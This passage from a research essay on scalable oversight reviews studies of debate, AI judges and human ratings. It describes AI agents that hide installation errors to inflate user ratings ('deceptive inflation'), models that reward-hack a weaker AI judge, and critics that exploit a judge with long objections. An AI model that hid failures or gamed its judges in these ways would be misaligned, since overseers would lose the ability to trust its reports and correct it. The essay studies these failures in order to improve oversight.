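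An earlier paper, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, works this out for an AI agent that installs software and can add a command to hide error messages. The user sees only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth enough that the agent always tries, and the other outcomes have these invented values for the user:

| What happened | What the log shows | Value to the user |
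|---|---|---|
| The installation failed and the agent left the error visible | An error message | −2 |
| The agent skipped the installation | Nothing | 0 |
| The installation failed and the agent hid the error | Nothing | −5 |

When the log shows nothing, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation. They therefore rate the empty log at

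0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

This is better than −2, so an agent that learns from the ratings will hide its errors. If the user were more than 40% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure, they would rate it below −2, and hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's rating.

Suppose the developer knows about the 20% and that the user rates a skipped installation 0. If *h* is the value of a hidden failure, then −1 = 0.2*h*, so *h* = −5. The user has never knowingly rated a hidden failure, but the developer can infer from their ratings how bad they would find one. An agent that learns from the corrected values leaves the error visible.

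The correction depends on the developer being right about the user's beliefs. A developer who thought the user's suspicion was 50% would calculate *h* = −2, the same as for a visible failure, and the agent would have no reason to prefer honesty. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about beliefs cause only small mistakes about values if the ratings and beliefs together determine the values.

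A user's ratings sometimes fit more than one set of values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely and rates the log at 6, each could be worth 6, but success with the command could also be worth 12 and success without it 0. A system that inferred the second pair of values would learn to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

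Lang and colleagues compared the two ways of learning in four small simulations with an artificial user. Ordinary learning never found the best behaviour, while learning that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three of the four. This kind of ambiguity explains the one failure. It was also present in one of the successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

People don't usually imagine every possible sequence of events behind a log, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. Let *f*ᵢ be how strongly feature *i* is really present, *b*ᵢ how strongly the judge believes it is present, and *w*ᵢ how much the judge cares about it. Then

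rating = Σ*w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ, and true value = Σ*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ.

For example, suppose a reviewer gives +1 to valid code without a security hole and −4 to valid code with a hole they notice, so a hole lowers the score by 5. The reviewer gives +1 to a third piece of code because they miss its hole. A developer who knows the reviewer missed the hole can work out that the code's true value to the reviewer is 1 − 5 = −4.

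If the reviewer had never noticed a hole in anything, their ratings would be consistent with any value for holes, including a positive one. Lang and Forré show that one example in which the reviewer notices the hole can be enough to determine that value, even if they miss holes elsewhere. But this method doesn't work for a flaw that no person ever recognises.

Someone also has to supply the belief model. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal features to represent what really happened. They would represent the judge's beliefs by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version that might share the judge's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it.

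The method suits the mixed view well because it keeps what a person cares about and replaces their false beliefs. Sobel justifies preferring informed desires in the same way. In the hospital example, a developer could count the minister's approval as support for saving lives but not for the policy. But the method corrects only beliefs, so it wouldn't undo an adviser's gradual influence on what the minister cares about.

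### Deception as an inflated estimate

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan, Emmons used an example from his childhood to explain the account of deception in the 2024 paper he worked on with Lang. His parents would ask him to clean the house, but he wanted to go out and play. He could sweep the dirt under the couch, so that his parents thought the house was cleaner than it was.

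Let G(*s*) be the true value of what happened and G_obs(*s*) the value the person estimates from what they see. The overestimate is

E⁺(*s*) = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*)).

The hidden failure is worth −5 and the user rates it −1, so the user overestimates it by 4. Lang and colleagues compare a system's behaviour with the behaviour that would be best by the person's true preferences. They call the system's behaviour *deceptive inflation* if both the average overestimate and the person's average estimate are higher than under the best behaviour. Hiding the error meets both conditions, since the honest alternative has an overestimate of 0 and a rating of −2.

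The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything or to have a theory of what people believe. Emmons said this was deliberate, because trial and error in training can produce such behaviour without either. If a confused person thought a robot had cleaned the whole house whenever it opened the fridge, the robot would learn in training to open the fridge. The definition can therefore cover manipulation that nobody planned, which fits less easily into Klenk's account.

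A system can also raise its ratings by correcting people who underestimate it, even though this makes its work worse. Emmons's example is a child who carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him cleaning, although this takes longer and blocks the television. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the person sees, behaviour that is best by the ratings but not by true value must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

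Filan noticed that the best possible behaviour might teach people a lot about the world, so an ordinary system could count as deceptive just because it taught them less. Emmons said that he and his colleagues had considered letting researchers choose a different standard of comparison, but decided against it because the choice could change the meaning of the definition too much.

If the person's own rating defined quality, the overestimate, like ε, would always be zero. If G is the ideal verdict, the definition works well for deceit aimed at real judges but can't identify an answer that fools the ideal judge.

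### Errors that occur together

The judges' errors become especially hard to estimate when AI systems do research that people struggle to evaluate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. Some of that work, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, has no clear test of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

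Researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if people deploy a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken safety assessment, they may not get the chance to learn from later evidence.

Errors by AI systems may also be harder for reviewers to catch. Training on approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Some mistakes would also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for.

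People can combine research results badly even when each result is sound within its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is false and all ten are mistaken, that probability is at least 10%. The ten papers therefore provide little protection against an error in the shared theory, though they may look much more convincing than one.

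Papers can share errors because the agents have the same training, the reviewers have the same biases, or everyone uses the same methods. Some of these links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are hidden, and a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them seem related. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the problem, since someone must still judge how much the answers depend on each other. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concludes that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to judge this.

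Irving's overwrite rule doesn't assume that errors are independent, since Bob may rewrite whichever answers hurt Alice most. But shared errors can make the necessary ε very large. If 300 of the 700 "yes" votes depend on one false assumption, correcting it leaves 400 out of 1,000, and Alice loses her majority. To guard against that, a developer would have to let Bob rewrite 300 answers. Alice would then need more than 800 "yes" votes to win, and many true conclusions would fail.

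## Testing judges on questions with known answers

Researchers can test whether more time, information or help reduces judges' errors, but only on questions whose answers they already know. They ask judges for verdicts, give them the extra time, information or help, ask again, and compare how many verdicts match the known answers each time.

Scoring judges this way depends on the evidential reading, since a judge can be right 60% of the time only if something other than the judge's verdict makes an answer right. Someone who holds the mixed view can still use the scores by assuming that the ideal judge would give the known answers. That assumption seems safe for questions such as whether airliners have ever flown faster than sound.

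The known answer may rest on human judgement. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about short stories they weren't allowed to read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who could read the story, and 74% after talking to one such person who argued for an answer chosen at random. The researchers picked questions that every reader with unlimited time got right and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong. The scores therefore also show how often the judges agreed with people in a better position to answer, which is what matters on the mixed view.

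### Debate against a mistaken belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps people who start with the wrong idea about a subject. The researchers chose ten technical topics that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or haven't built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants held the false belief.

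Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, but someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever existed will naturally think that it only funded exploratory research on them in the 1970s.

Next, some participants read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Everyone then chose again. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment.

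| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The single adviser made people more confident than the debate did, without making them more accurate.

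The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if people had changed their answers at random. Of the 23 who changed, we would then expect 13 or 14 to have moved to the right answer. Since 19 did, the debate seems to have done more than make people change answers at random. But the group still got only 53 of 92 questions right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects people than that their answers are reliable afterwards.

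Debate helped people with a false general belief the most, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of people with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%.

In another version, the final question was about a different claim on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, participants had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered about the claim they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that debate changed people's wider beliefs, but the evidence is weak because the result isn't significantly better than guessing.

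Judges who were confident after reading a debate about a claim were more likely to be right about it. Of all the judges who had read a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. A developer could therefore get more accurate verdicts by discarding the hesitant ones, but would have many fewer left.

### Votes and discussions

The researchers also sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

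Part of this gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of each other, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

Suppose debate raises each judge's accuracy from 45% to 60%. The majority's accuracy then rises from 42.5% to 64.8%, a gain of 22 points instead of 15. Voting makes a group more accurate than its members when they are right more than half the time, and less accurate when they are right less than half the time.

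It also doesn't reliably correct a mistake that most of the group shares. After the debate, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time in groups where most members had started with the false general belief, compared with 86% in groups where most had started with the true one.

Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In some sessions, groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When people instead talked individually with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

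### People with strong views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 because many people already had firm opinions on them, as few do about mirror molecules. They asked 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics whether particular claims were true. Someone who rightly believes that masks work could still misjudge one of these claims, that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

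The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and judges could question them. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, which took about 11 minutes each.

| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
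| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Its advantage over the single adviser was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance. The overall pattern matches what Carro and colleagues found, even though the topics, AI models and strength of people's opinions differed.

The study also shows what a real judge's approval can be worth as evidence. An endorsement from the health adviser's invented judge made a recommendation 75% likely to be good. From the results of Rahman and colleagues, we can work out that judges ended up agreeing with a single adviser in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. If the adviser is right half the time, an answer the judge accepts is then right with probability

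0.84 / (0.84 + 0.63) ≈ 57%.

False arguments were less persuasive than true ones, but when a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge still gave it up about half the time.

Judges with a single adviser were also badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debates, the score was 0.231, only a little better than always saying 50%.

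Debate also leaves judges open to persuasion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetoric could pull verdicts towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

People can easily do better than an adviser that argues for a random answer, because trusting it is no better than guessing. Most AI assistants give the answer they rate as most likely, and they are usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can catch the mistakes of this kind of assistant.

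Each of 106 freelancers received 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into or from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

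The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted them all without researching would have done just as well.

Research made people more confident in the right answers on average, but it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Many participants reasoned that if they found nothing to contradict the AI, it was probably right. The questions were hard enough that a non-expert could easily miss the contradiction. Experts who looked at the lists for questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead anyone towards the right answer.

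This is a reason to be careful about describing an ideal judge as a real one with more time. The health minister became surer of a bad policy after a month with the adviser's archive, and something similar happened here, even though people could use the whole internet and no adviser controlled what they read. Twenty minutes may be too short, and an expert would probably have used them better. But more time may not help if judges spend it looking for support for an answer they have already seen. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports a related problem in fact-checking. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people who worked without the AI.

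Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model and people on their own. On factual questions, those who exchanged the fewest messages with the model did best. This suggests that people answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That is a sensible way to get a high score, but it catches few of the model's mistakes. A judge who approves every answer from a model that is right 99% of the time scores 99% without catching any mistakes. Tests with known answers should therefore separately report judges' accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong.

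### AI judges and the reward signal

People are too slow to judge every answer during training, so developers often use an AI judge that is weaker than the model it trains. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to eight such judges and collected more than 75,000 verdicts. The results were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information. The larger AI judges probably knew most of the facts already.

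In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a more exact condition. They used programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, and its verdict would serve as the reward in training.

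The experiment tested five pairs of models, each made up of a judge and a critic. In three pairs, adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it made no real difference. In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did much less checking once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the better critics were always paired with judges that checked their objections, we can't tell which factor matters more.

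Further rounds of argument made no difference. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, with much less work than a full debate.

In these tests, the judge faces a fixed model. A harder test is to train a model on the judge's verdicts, since the model can then learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters.

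The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. In debate training, the model being trained also learned to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a fraction *r* of the votes approved it, the solver received a reward of *r* and the critic 1 − *r*. They knew the correct answers but didn't use them in either kind of training.

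Under ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. With a critic, approval rose less and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers need known answers to tell when accuracy peaks and ordinary training should stop. Without those answers, they would have mistaken the rising approval for steady progress.

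Debate training worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The judge could still be exploited, but by the critic instead of the solver. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

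### When a correct minority gives way

Discussion among AI judges can also make their judgments worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and the others the false one, and let them discuss each debate. Judges in the minority were much more likely than the rest to change their minds, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong.

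| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The correct judges gave way more often even though they had been more confident before the discussion. Requiring the panel to agree did the most harm, reducing the accuracy of three-copy panels from 49% to 44%, mainly because discussion led panels with a correct majority to abandon the right answer.

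Judges in the varied panels had different invented backgrounds and could be different models. In these panels, the mistaken minority changed its verdict more often. The difference is clear in panels of seven judges but could be chance in panels of three. The experiment also can't show whether the different models or the different backgrounds caused the difference.

The judges were AIs that had been told what to believe, so the finding may not apply to people. In the human discussions, about as many people abandoned a right answer as adopted one. The finding is still relevant to HCH and other proposals that use many copies of one judge. A thousand copies of Hugh would be more like the panels of identical judges than the varied ones, and if they behaved the same way, a copy who noticed something the others had missed might abandon it.

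### What known answers leave out

The longest of these human tests gave people about 20 minutes per question, but the ideal judges in the proposals think for days or, in Carlsmith's example, a thousand years. Improvement over such short periods doesn't show whether a judge's opinion would eventually settle, or where. Debate might help quickly and then stop helping, or long reflection might undo mistakes that short research reinforces.

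The debaters were also a fairly mild test of the judges. In the human experiments, researchers told existing models which side to argue. None of the models had been trained against these judges, as a real system would be if the judges' verdicts were its reward. Carro and colleagues say their results therefore describe the average case, not the worst one.

All the human experiments in this section left out questions of value. Carro and colleagues explain that people's strongest beliefs are often about politically divisive subjects, which frequently have no agreed truth to score against. Researchers could measure whether a debate changes someone's mind about an ice rink and a hospice, but a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement. Carro and colleagues plan to study such questions separately, with other measures.

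These experiments don't test value judgments, where the definitional reading is most plausible. They offer some guidance on how to find the deaths at home under the hospital policy, but none on how to weigh those deaths against shorter waits. A procedure that helps people get facts right could still push their values in an arbitrary direction.

### A test of convergence

Even without an answer key, researchers could learn something about questions of value by checking whether separate groups move towards the same verdict as they get more time. If they do, an ideal judge may have a definite verdict to reach. Otherwise, defining a good answer as "what people would conclude after long reflection" may not pick out any one answer.

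Suppose researchers randomly divide 100 people into 20 groups of five. Every group gets the same records about the rink and the hospice and can read them in any order, but the groups have no contact with each other. Members write down their verdicts privately after an hour, a day, a week and a month. The table shows two possible results.

| Time | Groups for the hospice, if they converge | Groups for the hospice, if they don't |
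|---|---|---|
| An hour | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| A day | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| A week | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| A month | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Members of each group might agree more and more in both cases, so the researchers have to compare the groups with each other. If each group were equally likely to end up on either side, 15 or more would end up on the same side only about 4% of the time.

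If the groups converged, someone who holds the mixed view could use the one-month verdict as a provisional answer key and count how often people's one-hour verdicts differ from it. If the groups settled firmly on opposite verdicts, the verdict would depend on something like the order of reading, and anyone who defines a good answer by human endorsement would need a reason to prefer one group's verdict.

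Convergence wouldn't prove that the verdict is right, because separate groups can make the same mistake. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) looked at 100 human groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Eleven groups agreed on the right answer and 13 agreed on a wrong one. The rest didn't fully agree, if we count the last recorded choices of people who never spoke. The convergence test should therefore include some puzzles with known answers, like this one, to show how often groups that converge are right.

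The experiment could also test for manipulation. Researchers could give half the groups hospital records that leave out deaths at home, and a way to discover those deaths. If those groups found the omission within a month and came to agree with the others, that would be some evidence that time protects judges against this kind of deceit. If they only grew more confident, as people did after researching GPT-4's wrong answers, longer deliberation would be a poor safeguard.

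A partial precedent is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 on risks such as nuclear war, climate change and AI. It lasted four months and involved 89 experts and 80 people with outstanding forecasting records, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the participants talked to each other and could win money for accuracy, and the organisers hoped that they would converge on good predictions. They didn't in most categories, and in 2023 the institute ran a follow-up project to find out why the two sides still disagreed about AI. Since the participants disagreed even about questions of fact, although most of the answers can't be checked yet, there is little reason to expect quick agreement about values.

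AI models would be much cheaper to use than people, but they agree with each other too easily. Shao replaced each person in the card puzzle with an AI agent that started from that person's own first answer. In groups where every human member had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the AI groups, depending on the model's settings. On a reworded puzzle with the same logic, 74% of the groups of reasoning agents agreed on a wrong answer.

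In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues compared AI agents that read each other's answers with agents that reconsidered the same questions alone. Reading each other's answers made unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 percentage points more common, and the opinions of three agents that had debated repeatedly were worth little more than one independent opinion. So even a test with human groups would have to keep the groups apart, because if they had been in contact, their agreement might only show that one had persuaded the rest.

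Such a test is affordable. Carro and colleagues paid their participants between about £10 and £20 an hour. At £15 an hour, paying 100 people to spend 40 hours each on a question over a month would cost £60,000. A month is very short compared with a thousand years, so the result would show which way verdicts were moving but not where they would end.
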